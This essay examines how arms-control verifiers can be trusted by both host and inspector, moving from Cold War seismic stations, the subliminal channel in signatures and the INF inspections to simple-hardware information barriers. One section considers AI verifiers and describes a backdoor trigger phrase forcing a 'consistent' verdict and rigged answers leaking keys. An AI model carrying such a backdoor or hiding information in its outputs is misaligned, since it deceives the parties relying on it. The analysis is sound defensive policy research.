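# Capability and Inspectability in AI Systems Used for Treaty Verification

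## What a treaty verifier does and why both sides must trust it

Arms-control treaties limit the weapons governments may build or keep, and each government that signs one wants to know whether the others are complying. Verification is how they find out. States declare what they hold, inspectors visit and take measurements, and officials judge whether the evidence fits the declarations. A verifier is a device or program whose output officials use as evidence. It can be as simple as a radiation counter, and researchers working on possible agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that it could be an AI system that reviews a rival state's code and data.

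The host is the party whose weapons, sites or computers are examined, and the inspecting party is the one that relies on the result. Brotz points out in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* that nuclear limits between two states have historically been reciprocal, so each government plays both roles in turn. Writers on AI agreements sometimes use other names. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows "Prover" and "Verifier" from computer security for the two parties, so its Verifier is a government body or a third party, not a machine.

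Treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly dealt with missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count without learning how a warhead works. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, this was because delivery systems were a good proxy for what a state could do in a nuclear war, and because it was hard to confirm the dismantling of a warhead without exposing its design. Göttsche and Kirchner (2017) expect nuclear-armed states to refuse any inspection that reveals warhead design, whether or not the inspector's country has nuclear weapons. The UK government (2010), reporting on joint work with Norway, wrote that unrestricted access would also breach obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

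Suppose a host presents a sealed container and declares that it holds a nuclear warhead. The inspectors may not open it. A detector can record the gamma rays and neutrons that escape through the wall, but a detailed recording would reveal secrets about the design. The usual answer is an information barrier, a system that processes the secret measurements and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Tolk (2007) stresses in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that the barrier consists of procedures as well as technology.

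*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes how the host can share a result without revealing the secret measurement behind it. The two parties agree in advance on a threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The system measures the actual mass but displays only whether it is above the threshold. Passing this test does not fully confirm the declaration, since a lump of plutonium that was never part of a warhead could also pass. The parties would therefore want to agree on several such tests.

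### Two opposite fears

The inspecting party fears that the device will show a green light whatever the container holds, perhaps because an engineer on the host's side built in a hidden switch. The host fears that the device will reveal more than the light shows, through a radio signal or a memory chip that still holds the measurement when the inspectors leave.

Authentication assures the inspecting party that the verifier reports truthfully and has no hidden switch, while certification assures the host that it leaks nothing beyond the agreed answer. (Some physicists, Göttsche and Kirchner among them, also use "authentication" for confirming that an object is a warhead.) Brotz reduces both to one test, that the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. Most of the difficulty lies in ruling out other functions, because a demonstration can show that a box detects plutonium but not that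 it does nothing else. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that developers of prototype barriers have struggled to prove the absence of hidden switches and side channels (unintended routes by which information escapes), and that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system.

MacArthur and colleagues listed the design principles that serve each side, and the two lists are nearly the same. Both favour simplicity, minimal functionality and parts open to full inspection. Neither side should accept a "black box", by which they mean any element that it does not fully understand. The two sides come into conflict later, when each tries to gather evidence about the finished machine.

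The equipment is hard to trust partly because the barrier is designed to withhold the raw measurement, which would be the best evidence that the green light is correct. The order of inspection is also a problem, because whoever has the equipment alone could alter it, and so each party wants to be the last to examine it in private. Whichever party checks last, the other can't be sure the equipment was left unaltered. Brotz therefore treats even a commercial product as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it.

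On-site testing has the same problem. An inspector would like to insert an object of known content, unannounced, and check whether the light responds correctly. But these objects contain kilograms of nuclear material, and the test takes place in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how an inspector could insert a reference object without the host knowing which one it is, and a host who knows can make a rigged box give the right answer during the test.

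They propose random selection as a solution. The parties design the system together, the host certifies several identical copies, and the inspecting party then picks one copy to use and another to take home and take apart. The copy that goes home has never been near a warhead, so it holds no secrets. If the host has doctored *k* copies out of *n*, it gets away with cheating only when the copy in use is doctored and the copy taken home is clean, which has probability *k*(*n* − *k*) / *n*(*n* − 1). With six copies, the host does best by doctoring three, which succeeds three times in ten. If the inspecting party takes four copies home, the host's best chance falls to one in six. These odds depend on both parties keeping secure custody of the copies throughout, which MacArthur and colleagues concede can be cumbersome and expensive, and on the inspecting party recognising the doctoring when it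 takes a doctored copy apart.

### Capability and inspectability

That last assumption concerns inspectability, which is the degree to which a party can examine a verifier's parts and establish everything it can do. Capability is the range of treaty questions a verifier can answer and how accurately it answers them. A simple radiation counter is highly inspectable but has little capability. A needlessly tangled circuit that does the counter's job badly has little of either, so a designer does not automatically gain capability by giving up inspectability. The worry is that the hardest treaty questions may need verifiers that nobody can inspect fully.

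Inspectability differs from transparency, which depends on what the builder discloses. A host can hand over every drawing and line of code in good faith, and the inspecting party may still be unable to work out what the machine will do. The difference grows as equipment becomes more complex. Brotz observes that people can gain trust in a simple device by looking at it or X-raying it, while a programmable chip looks the same whatever program it holds.

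Publishing the source code, the text that programmers write, is not enough either, because other software translates it into the machine code that actually runs. Someone has to check the source against the agreed requirements, the machine code against the source, and the copy loaded in the device against the approved machine code. Brotz distinguishes two kinds of check. An exact comparison tests whether two files match bit for bit, and is quick and nearly certain. A functional comparison tests whether two different things, such as a page of requirements and a program, describe the same behaviour with nothing added. Its results are less certain, and Brotz notes that in many cases the tools for it are still a research topic or do not exist.

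Accuracy is distinct from inspectability. A box could give the right answer on ten thousand test containers and still contain a switch that none of the tests triggered. A counter that both sides understand completely might be wrong one time in twenty, but both sides would at least know the error rate and the reason for it.

### Verifiers that measure and verifiers that judge

In the container example, the machine measures whether plutonium is present in the agreed amount, and human officials decide what the result means for the treaty. Other treaty questions have no physical quantity to measure. A verifier has to use judgment to decide whether a record of computing work shows a forbidden computation, because the answer depends on what the code was for, whether the description is honest, and how the rule applies to a case its drafters may not have foreseen.

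Some work on AI agreements tries to keep verification to measurement. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, an AI chip, to check whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think classifying a chip's work from signals such as power use is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to fool the classifier, though even temporary access to the code would help.

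An invented agreement illustrates the work of a verifier that makes judgments. Two rival states promise that their listed AI data centres will run only declared work, and each operator keeps a log. Its contents would resemble those that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sketches for company audits: the type of work, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data for every job. The inspecting party picks entries at random. Inside the host's secure facility, the verifier reads the code and data behind each selected entry and outputs either "consistent" or "investigate". An "investigate" result sends human inspectors to ask questions and is not a finding of breach.

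Such a verifier would cover only part of the problem. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared work is compliant and checking that no undeclared work takes place, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. For known sites, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the data centre's link to the outside world. It would record a timestamped hash (a short fingerprint that identifies data without revealing it) of all traffic, and the operator would later have to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. The proposal expressly leaves open whether the declared jobs are allowed. A person or a machine would still have to read the jobs to check this, and the host will not want foreign inspectors reading its most valuable code.

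Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could do this reading and release only a non-sensitive result, acting as an information barrier that also makes the judgment. In 2024 they estimated that this was one to four years away, and warned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy. Both of the old fears apply here too. The inspecting party has to worry about a backdoor, such as a phrase that always produces "consistent" when planted in a record. The host has to worry that the other side has rigged the pattern of answers to leak secrets. Each answer carries one bit, so a thousand answers could leak three 256-bit encryption keys.

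No agreement of this kind is in force. After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also planned a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents, but experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to take up comprehensive governance of AI. The agenda reported in UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* includes exchanging practices for testing models but not inspections. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in China in November and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears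 in no written statement from the talks, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A France-led declaration on AI safety has government signatories but is non-binding (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

There are many verification proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of them; seven include on-site inspectors and three include rerunning declared work to check it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes starting with companies, which would report how they use their computing power and have outside auditors check the reports. Most of the technology is immature. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the tools had yet to be built or stress-tested. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still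 found them unready to deploy in a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*.

### Why having the weights is not enough

With present technology, any AI system able to judge such records would be a neural network, a program made of many small units arranged in layers. In a common design, each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. No programmer chooses the weights. They start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them slightly, over a very large number of examples, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.

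A single unit in a neural network can be easy to read. Suppose one receives the chip-hours measured for a job, *m*, and the chip-hours declared, *d*, with weights of 1 and −1 and a fixed subtraction of 100. Its output is max(0, *m* − *d* − 100), which is above zero only when the job has overrun its declaration by more than 100 chip-hours. Large networks are harder to read because they have billions of weights, and most of their units take in the outputs of other units instead of named quantities. Each weight's effect depends on all the others, so a rule such as "output 'consistent' whenever this phrase appears" need not be stored in any one place where a reader could find it.

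With all the weights, an inspector can calculate exactly what the network will output for any one record, but the treaty question is about every record the host might submit. If records are 1,000 words long and draw on a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^4,699 possible records, far too many to test. Reasoning about the network's structure has a similar problem. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with only 300 units has up to 2^300, or roughly 10^90, on-off patterns, each with its own formula for the output. Small networks are more tractable than this count suggests because many of those patterns never occur and analysts can sometimes rule out large groups of them at once.

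Of Brotz's two kinds of comparison, the exact one is trivial for a neural network, since matching hashes would prove that the network running in the host's building is exactly the one both sides approved. The functional one would require checking billions of numbers against a page of treaty language and establishing that the network does what the page requires and nothing more. The published source code would hardly help, because it mostly describes the arrangement of the layers and could be identical for an honest network and a rigged one. Random selection would also lose most of its value, because the copy of the program that the inspecting party took home to pull apart would be a file it already had.

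## Cold War disputes over equipment supplied by the other side

American and Soviet negotiators argued for almost thirty years over instruments that one side would supply for use on the other's territory. The instruments were far simpler than neural networks, but they raised the same fears of rigging and spying.

### Sealed seismic stations

The argument began with underground nuclear tests. An explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers can record the shaking from thousands of kilometres away, but in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and Soviet officials saw such visits as a cover for spying. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists met in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons. They suggested placing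 sealed, unmanned seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers, and people soon called these "black boxes". (The name referred to the seal, not to the broader sense in which MacArthur and colleagues use the term.)

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations in a December 1962 letter. He wanted Soviet crews to fly the sealed equipment in and out, but he would accept foreign staff on the trips if Soviet officials could take precautions against spying. He seems to have worried more about the foreign staff than about the equipment.

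Washington wanted more stations in addition to visits by inspectors, and the talks then failed over the number of visits. The resulting 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Each side checked the other with its own satellites and sensors, so they never had to decide who would build a black box or how to check one. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor Soviet tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963, without the worldwide network that experts had once thought necessary.

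The idea returned in 1977, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Their plan included high-quality "national seismic stations" on one another's territory. Soviet negotiators accepted the stations in principle, but the delegations disagreed over whose instruments they would use. American equipment on Soviet soil might contain a listening device, while Soviet equipment might fail to record the tremors from a nuclear test. The talks stopped in November 1980 without a treaty or an agreement on the equipment.

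Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, were working on a seismic station that might satisfy both sides. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, they put the sensors in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig the sensors out would shake the ground, and the sensors would record the shaking. This protected the sensors, but the data still had to cross the host's territory to reach the inspecting party.

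### Data the host can read but not forge

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, spent years on message authentication, which means proving that a message came from its supposed sender and that nobody has altered it. Authentication alone does not assure the inspecting party that the whole verifier is trustworthy, because an authentic message can still come from a faulty or rigged sensor.

If the station transmits plain numbers, the host can intercept them and substitute the record of a quiet day. The obvious fix is to encrypt everything inside the sealed package with a key the host does not have. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the station takes a 48-bit reading, adds 16 zeros, and encrypts all 64 bits together so that each part of the result depends on every part of the input. The inspecting party decrypts each block and accepts it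 only if it ends in 16 zeros. A host without the key can send a made-up block but can't control what it decrypts to. Only 2^48 of the 2^64 possible blocks produce the right ending, so on average one forged block in 2^16, or 65,536, passes. The general rule, in Simmons (1986), *The Practice of Authentication*, is that a forger has one chance in 2^*r* of passing a check on *r* bits of expected information, provided that the forger cannot break the cipher.

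Full encryption protects the inspecting party, but the host then has a foreign device on its territory sending messages the host cannot read. A 48-bit message might describe the ground's movement or carry intercepted radio traffic.

Simmons proposed message authentication without secrecy, which lets the host decrypt everything that leaves its soil. With an ordinary cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts, so a host that could read messages could also forge them. The inspecting party can prevent this by using a new key for each message and giving it to the host once the message has arrived. Until then the host has to trust the sender, and Simmons thought this might be too great a risk if the message was very long.

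Public-key cryptography, which was new in the 1970s, removes the delay. It uses one key to encrypt and a different key to decrypt, and nobody can feasibly work out the encryption key from the decryption key. The encryption key remains secret. The host receives the decryption key before the station starts work, decrypts each message, and compares the contents with what it expects before passing the message on. The host can read every message, but it is no more able to forge one than before.

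The station produced about 100 million bits of seismic data a day, and the designers chose RSA, a public-key method, to sign them. A digital signature is a number attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The designers also worried that a government embarrassed by a signed record could claim that the official holding the key had defected and forged it. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes their solution, which was to have the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them.

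### Hidden bits in a valid message

Simmons then found a way for the inspecting party to cheat. The host's check works only if each message has a single valid encrypted form. The designers could secretly build a cipher with two encryption keys, both producing messages that the host's one decryption key opens correctly. The station would use one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host would decrypt the message, find the seismic reading it expected, and let it through. The inspecting party, which has both encryption keys, would encrypt the same reading with each and see which version arrived.

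Simmons called this the subliminal channel. In its original form, every hidden bit used up one of the *r* bits that protected against forgery. Some digital signature schemes let a sender hide bits without losing any of that protection. In the two schemes he examined in 1985, signing makes a message three times as long. One third of the bits carries the message, another third's worth protects against forgery, and the remaining third has no function, so a sender can fill it with anything.

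One of these schemes, by Taher ElGamal, is simple enough to work through with small numbers. Suppose a sealed device in a missile silo has to report whether a missile is present. The device and the inspecting party share a secret number, *u* = 7. The host and everyone else know the prime number 23, the base 5, and the public key 17, which is the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23. The message is *m* = 1, meaning "missile present".

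To sign, the device picks a number *r* that shares no factor with 22. It calculates *x*, the remainder when 5^*r* is divided by 23. It then finds the number *y* for which *ux* + *ry* and *m* leave the same remainder when divided by 22, and sends *m*, *x* and *y*. The host calculates the remainder when 17^*x* × *x*^*y* is divided by 23. If the signature is genuine, this equals the remainder for 5^*m*, which here is 5.

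If the device picks *r* = 3, it sends *x* = 10 and *y* = 21. When divided by 23, 17^10 leaves a remainder of 4 and 10^21 leaves 7. Their product is 28, which leaves 5, so the host accepts the signature. If the device picks *r* = 5, it sends *x* = 20 and *y* = 3. The two remainders are now 16 and 19. Their product is 304, which also leaves 5, so the host accepts this signature too, and it conveys the same report as the first.

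The inspecting party knows that *u* = 7, so it can recover *r* from a signature. For the signature with *x* = 20 and *y* = 3, 7 × 20 + 3*r* must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 22. Since 7 × 20 leaves 8, 3*r* must leave 15, so *r* = 5. If the designers agreed beforehand that 3 means a northern silo and 5 a southern one, the signature reveals that the device is at a southern silo. These numbers allow ten values of *r*, so three signatures could identify any one of 1,000 silos.

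A host could defeat this toy version by trying all ten values, but could not do so with a prime hundreds of digits long. Simmons showed that detecting the hidden message is then as hard as breaking the signature scheme. An honest device picks *r* at random, so no particular signature looks suspicious. To rule out cheating, the host would have to establish how the device picks *r*, and the messages contain no evidence of that.

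*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 scheme, which Simmons said the United States had really considered, to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *Nuclear Command and Control* puts the number of missiles at 100 and says giant trucks would move them around at random, so that a surprise attack would have to destroy every silo. Each silo would hold a Russian sensor package that signed a single bit indicating whether a missile was present. Ten extra bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so if the packages could secretly send them, the Soviet Union could have located every missile.

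ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the episode from Simmons's account. A sealed unit was to hold the sensor, the transmitter and a Soviet-made cryptographic module. Sandia's job was only to help with the hardware, and other experts had already approved the protocol when Simmons noticed the flaw. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, thought his attack was sound in theory but easy to prevent in practice. The government never used the scheme, and Simmons put that down to cost. One reader of the blog doubted the background because the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 did not require a cut in Minuteman missiles. The blog suggests that Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX missile, though the mathematics is the same for either missile.

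The main way to prevent a hidden channel is to use a fully deterministic signature scheme, in which each message has exactly one valid signature. A device that signs "missile present" then cannot encode extra information in the signature. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA for this reason where a hidden channel would be unacceptable. The device can still leak a bit by failing at a prearranged moment.

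### Inspectors and their instruments, 1988–1990

The Soviet attitude to verification changed dramatically after 1985, according to the foreword to Kokeyev's *Verification* (1990). In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors check. The first American teams had 133 Soviet and East European sites to visit and took tape measures, flashlights, weight scales and cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*.

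The treaty's inspection protocol let the host's escorts examine everything the inspectors brought, at the point of entry and with the inspectors watching. The escorts could impound anything capable of functions unconnected with the inspection, a rule close to Brotz's test for verification equipment. An escort can apply the rule to a tape measure in seconds, but electronic instruments took much more negotiation.

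The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT), but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it. From 1982 to 1990, as van der Vink and Paine recount, the two governments renegotiated how to verify it. American officials said that distant seismometers measured Soviet explosions too imprecisely, and they pressed for an electronic method called CORRTEX. A crew puts an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb, and the explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the near end. An instrument on the surface repeatedly sends pulses down the cable and times the echoes from the crushed end. The echoes return sooner as the cable gets shorter, which shows how fast the shock wave is growing and therefore how powerful the explosion was.

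Soviet negotiators preferred seismic methods, which need no foreign crew beside a weapon. In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both seismic and cable measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Americans took their own equipment to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, the Soviets took theirs to Nevada, and each side measured a nuclear explosion there. The verification protocol they signed in 1990 allowed both cable measurements and seismometers on the host's territory for larger tests, and both countries then ratified the treaty.

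The American complaint about seismometers was partly political. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring and presented them as a fatal flaw. If this is right, some of the pressure for better equipment came from people who wanted testing to continue, and no instrument would have satisfied them.

The Soviet Union planned to convert some bases for the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, into bases for the SS-25, which it allowed. American officials feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so a neutron detector held outside the closed canister could distinguish the two.

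According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team took benchmark readings from both missiles at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. A memorandum of 21 December 1989 set the inspection procedure. The host could watch every measurement, and both sides recorded and plotted the data. If a reading came within 50 percent of the benchmark, the missile counted as legal. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister for the inspectors to look inside.

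Three similar warheads should give off about three times as many neutrons as one, so even a comparison with a 50 percent tolerance could separate the two missiles while telling the Americans little about the warheads. Shielding might still have lowered the count, but whatever the readings, the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened. At a base with nine canisters and one concealed SS-20, that choice would find the missile one time in nine. If the host took the same risk on six separate visits, its chance of getting caught would rise to about one in two.

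### The CargoScan standoff

The most serious quarrel was at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk that still made SS-25s. American inspectors lived beside the gate and checked what left the plant. The SS-20 and SS-25 had railcars and canisters of similar size and physically similar first stages. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes an official history of the inspections, the main difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 in the SS-25. Soviet negotiators had themselves proposed letting the Americans use approved sensors and imaging devices at the factory. The Americans brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar.

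According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials, as hosts, had to approve the machine's technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings, and the Americans had to ship it and carry out safety tests. Soviet officials then had to approve the equipment and its operating procedures before scanning could begin.

In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised questions about storing data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The tape is the easiest to understand as a secrecy problem, because checking compliance required only the length of one stage, whereas a stored X-ray image could show much more of a missile that the treaty did not restrict. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered the questions point by point and said that the treaty and a recent memorandum already authorised the system, but the Soviet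 side disagreed.

On 1 March a railcar with a missile inside came out of the factory, and Peterson asked to scan it. Soviet officials refused because they had not yet agreed that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where it stayed under constant watch. On the evening of 9 March the plant's officials announced that the railcar would leave at once. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, and he had the canister opened so that his team could look inside. Two more missiles left that day without a scan.

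Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, in what was reportedly believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the INF Treaty (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The administration feared that conservative critics would use the dispute against the new arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. Lifflander (2015), writing in *The Moscow Times*, describes a disagreement over whether the machine was ready, while the official history describes a denial of American rights. Both descriptions fit the events, because the right to scan depended on the Soviets deciding that the machine was ready.

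The two governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days reviewing the equipment and procedures with the people on site. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these changes did not reduce CargoScan's capabilities under the memorandum. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March.

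### What the settlements depended on

INF inspectors could fall back on visual inspection, which is not possible in many later verification problems, including checking warheads. When a neutron reading was out of range or CargoScan was out of use, the host could open a canister and show them the missile, so neither side had to settle whether the electronics could be trusted.

The host's right of approval made foreign equipment acceptable, but it also let the host cause delays. An objection to a tape recorder could be sincere or a way to get missiles out without a scan, and the Americans at the gate could not be sure which. They could hold a railcar while diplomats argued, but only as long as the host tolerated it.

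The designers of the seismic stations hoped that building spare copies would reduce disputes. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes proposals in which one party would make several devices and the other would dismantle a sample, the method that MacArthur and colleagues later worked out for warhead detectors. Random selection suits a station that generates its own keys after it is sealed, because a copy dismantled before then contains no key to steal. It also offers some protection against a hidden channel, because the host can examine how a copy picks its random numbers.

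Simmons eventually believed that he had solved the data problem completely. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he links two or more authentication channels so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. None of the data is kept secret, and no group smaller than all the participants together can produce an undetectable forgery. He assumes, however, that a suitable data acquisition system already exists and that cheating can take place only in the handling of its data. False readings from a seismometer with a hidden flaw would therefore pass through his channels with valid signatures. The same problem arose when engineers turned from missiles to warheads. Mayhew and colleagues report that the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed information barriers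 between 1996 and 2002, ended with the authentication of the equipment still unresolved.

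## Devices simple enough to inspect completely

Complete inspection means that each party can check every part of a verifier against an agreed design and confirm that the verifier contains nothing else. This can be impossible if the parts are too numerous or too small. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that an information barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, which X-ray imaging cannot resolve. Even if every transistor were visible, an inspector who spent one second on each would need about 12 days for a chip with a million transistors and 32 years for one with a billion. The inspector would also have to check the stored software.

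The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes Cloudgap, a 1960s programme in which the US Atomic Energy Commission tested ways of showing an observer that it had destroyed a weapon. A 1969 report on the destruction of weapons concluded that such a demonstration would reveal many design secrets even at the lowest level of intrusion. Since the late 1980s, engineers have built information barriers to try to avoid revealing these secrets.

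### Attributes and templates

The attribute method, one of two that engineers have tried for deciding whether an object is a warhead, checks agreed properties one by one. The Trilateral Initiative used three: the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass of it, and limits on its mix of isotopes (forms of an element that differ in atomic weight).

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows which forms of cheating will go undetected. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms and a warhead contains 4, the host can keep nearly half the plutonium and still get a green light.

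The template method compares the object with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. It can distinguish types of warhead and detect missing material. According to Kütt and Glaser, it works with simple detectors in a few minutes, whereas attribute measurements can take hours. But the device has to store the reference measurement, which is secret.

The parties also need a genuine reference warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* suggests that a joint team get one by making an unannounced visit to a missile base. This is persuasive because a host could supply a fake only by putting fakes on the missiles it relies on for deterrence. Still, governments have to bring a classified object into the inspection, and Glaser and colleagues say that avoiding this was a main reason governments had preferred attributes.

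### Thirty years of prototypes

Kütt and Glaser compared the processors and software of the main prototypes. FPGAs, which appear several times in the comparison, are chips whose internal wiring a user can change by loading a file.

| Device | Method | Processor and speed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | attribute | Intel 186 and an FPGA, 6–25 MHz | custom |
| AMS/IB | attribute | Intel 386SX and 486DX, 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
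| NG-AMS | attribute | PC processor for the data; 8051 chip, 12 MHz, for the barrier | Windows XP for the data; custom for the barrier |
| TRIS | template | 586 | ROM-DOS and custom |
| NG-TRIS | template | AMD 586 and an FPGA, 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK-Norway | attribute | ATmega 2560, 16 MHz | custom, open source |
| IBX | template | Xilinx Zynq-7010, 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | template | MOS 6502, 1 MHz | custom, on an Apple IIe |

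Brookhaven National Laboratory started CIVET in the late 1980s. AMS/IB, which American researchers built to support the Trilateral Initiative, checked six attributes. Four of its computers collected data from the detectors, and a fifth combined the results and ran the user interface. Its successor, NG-AMS, had a very simple information barrier built around an 8-bit chip, but the computer that fed the barrier data ran Windows XP, a commercial operating system far too large for an inspection team to read.

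Sandia's TRIS put two separate computers in a tamper-proof box. Its early versions relied on a commercial instrument outside the box to sort the detector's pulses. The UK-Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, produced two devices. The first confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, which stood in for weapon material, and the second measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Both countries could read the schematics and code, which are public.

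Princeton's IBX, from 2015, shows that a simple design can still contain a complicated chip. Kütt and Glaser's team cut the analogue electronics to almost nothing by putting a fast commercial board behind the detector. The board's software was open source, but the design of its processor was proprietary, so an inspector with only a handful of parts to examine would still have had no way to check the main one.

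Kütt and Glaser set two conditions for a successful barrier. The host would have to accept measurements on classified items, and the inspecting party would have to be highly confident in the result, which might require direct access to the equipment after the inspection. They concluded that the two conditions "have never been met simultaneously". Most of the projects had named simplicity as a goal, but Kütt and Glaser thought nearly all had failed to achieve it.

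### An Apple IIe as a verifier

They responded by using a processor from the 1970s. IBX II runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, whose 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors. An inspector who spent one second on each could examine them all in about 70 minutes. The smallest features are around 8 micrometres wide, about 160 times the width of the 50-nanometre components that are too small for X-ray imaging. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a large working copy out of individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor may be better understood at the transistor level.

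The device follows the template method. A crystal of sodium iodide flashes when a gamma ray hits it, a light sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse, and the height of the pulse indicates the energy of the gamma ray. A converter on an expansion card turns each pulse height into a number from 0 to 255, and the 6502 counts how often each number occurs. It stops after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate of about 2,000 a second. Thorium rods around the crystal supply a peak of known energy, which the program uses to correct the scale. It then merges the 256 channels into twelve broad bins and compares them with the template:

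χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

*M*ᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the inspected object, *T*ᵢ is the template's count, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. A small total means a close match.

Suppose a template has three bins, with 10,000, 40,000 and 2,500 counts. A genuine item gives 10,100, 39,850 and 2,550, which differ from the template by 100, −150 and 50. Squaring each difference and dividing by the template's count gives 1, 0.56 and 1, a total of about 2.6. Radioactive decay is random, so even two runs on the same object differ by about this much. A doctored item gives 10,100, 39,400 and 3,000, so the terms are 1, 9 and 100, a total of 110. Most of that total comes from the excess of 500 counts in the smallest bin, which would have added only about 6 in the 40,000-count bin.

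With all twelve bins, chance alone should produce a total of around 11 or 12. Kütt and Glaser set the pass mark at 100, which they describe as arbitrary. Real warheads of one type differ slightly because of age and manufacturing, so two governments would have to negotiate the pass mark. Raising it would cause fewer false alarms but leave more room for cheating.

Tests of the device used small laboratory sources. The reference item was cobalt-60, and the invalid item was the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added. In 150 measurements of each, the two groups of χ² values were clearly separate. The published results do not include error rates. If none of the 150 invalid runs passed, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as about 2 percent, since at that rate there is roughly a one in twenty chance of seeing no false passes in 150 runs.

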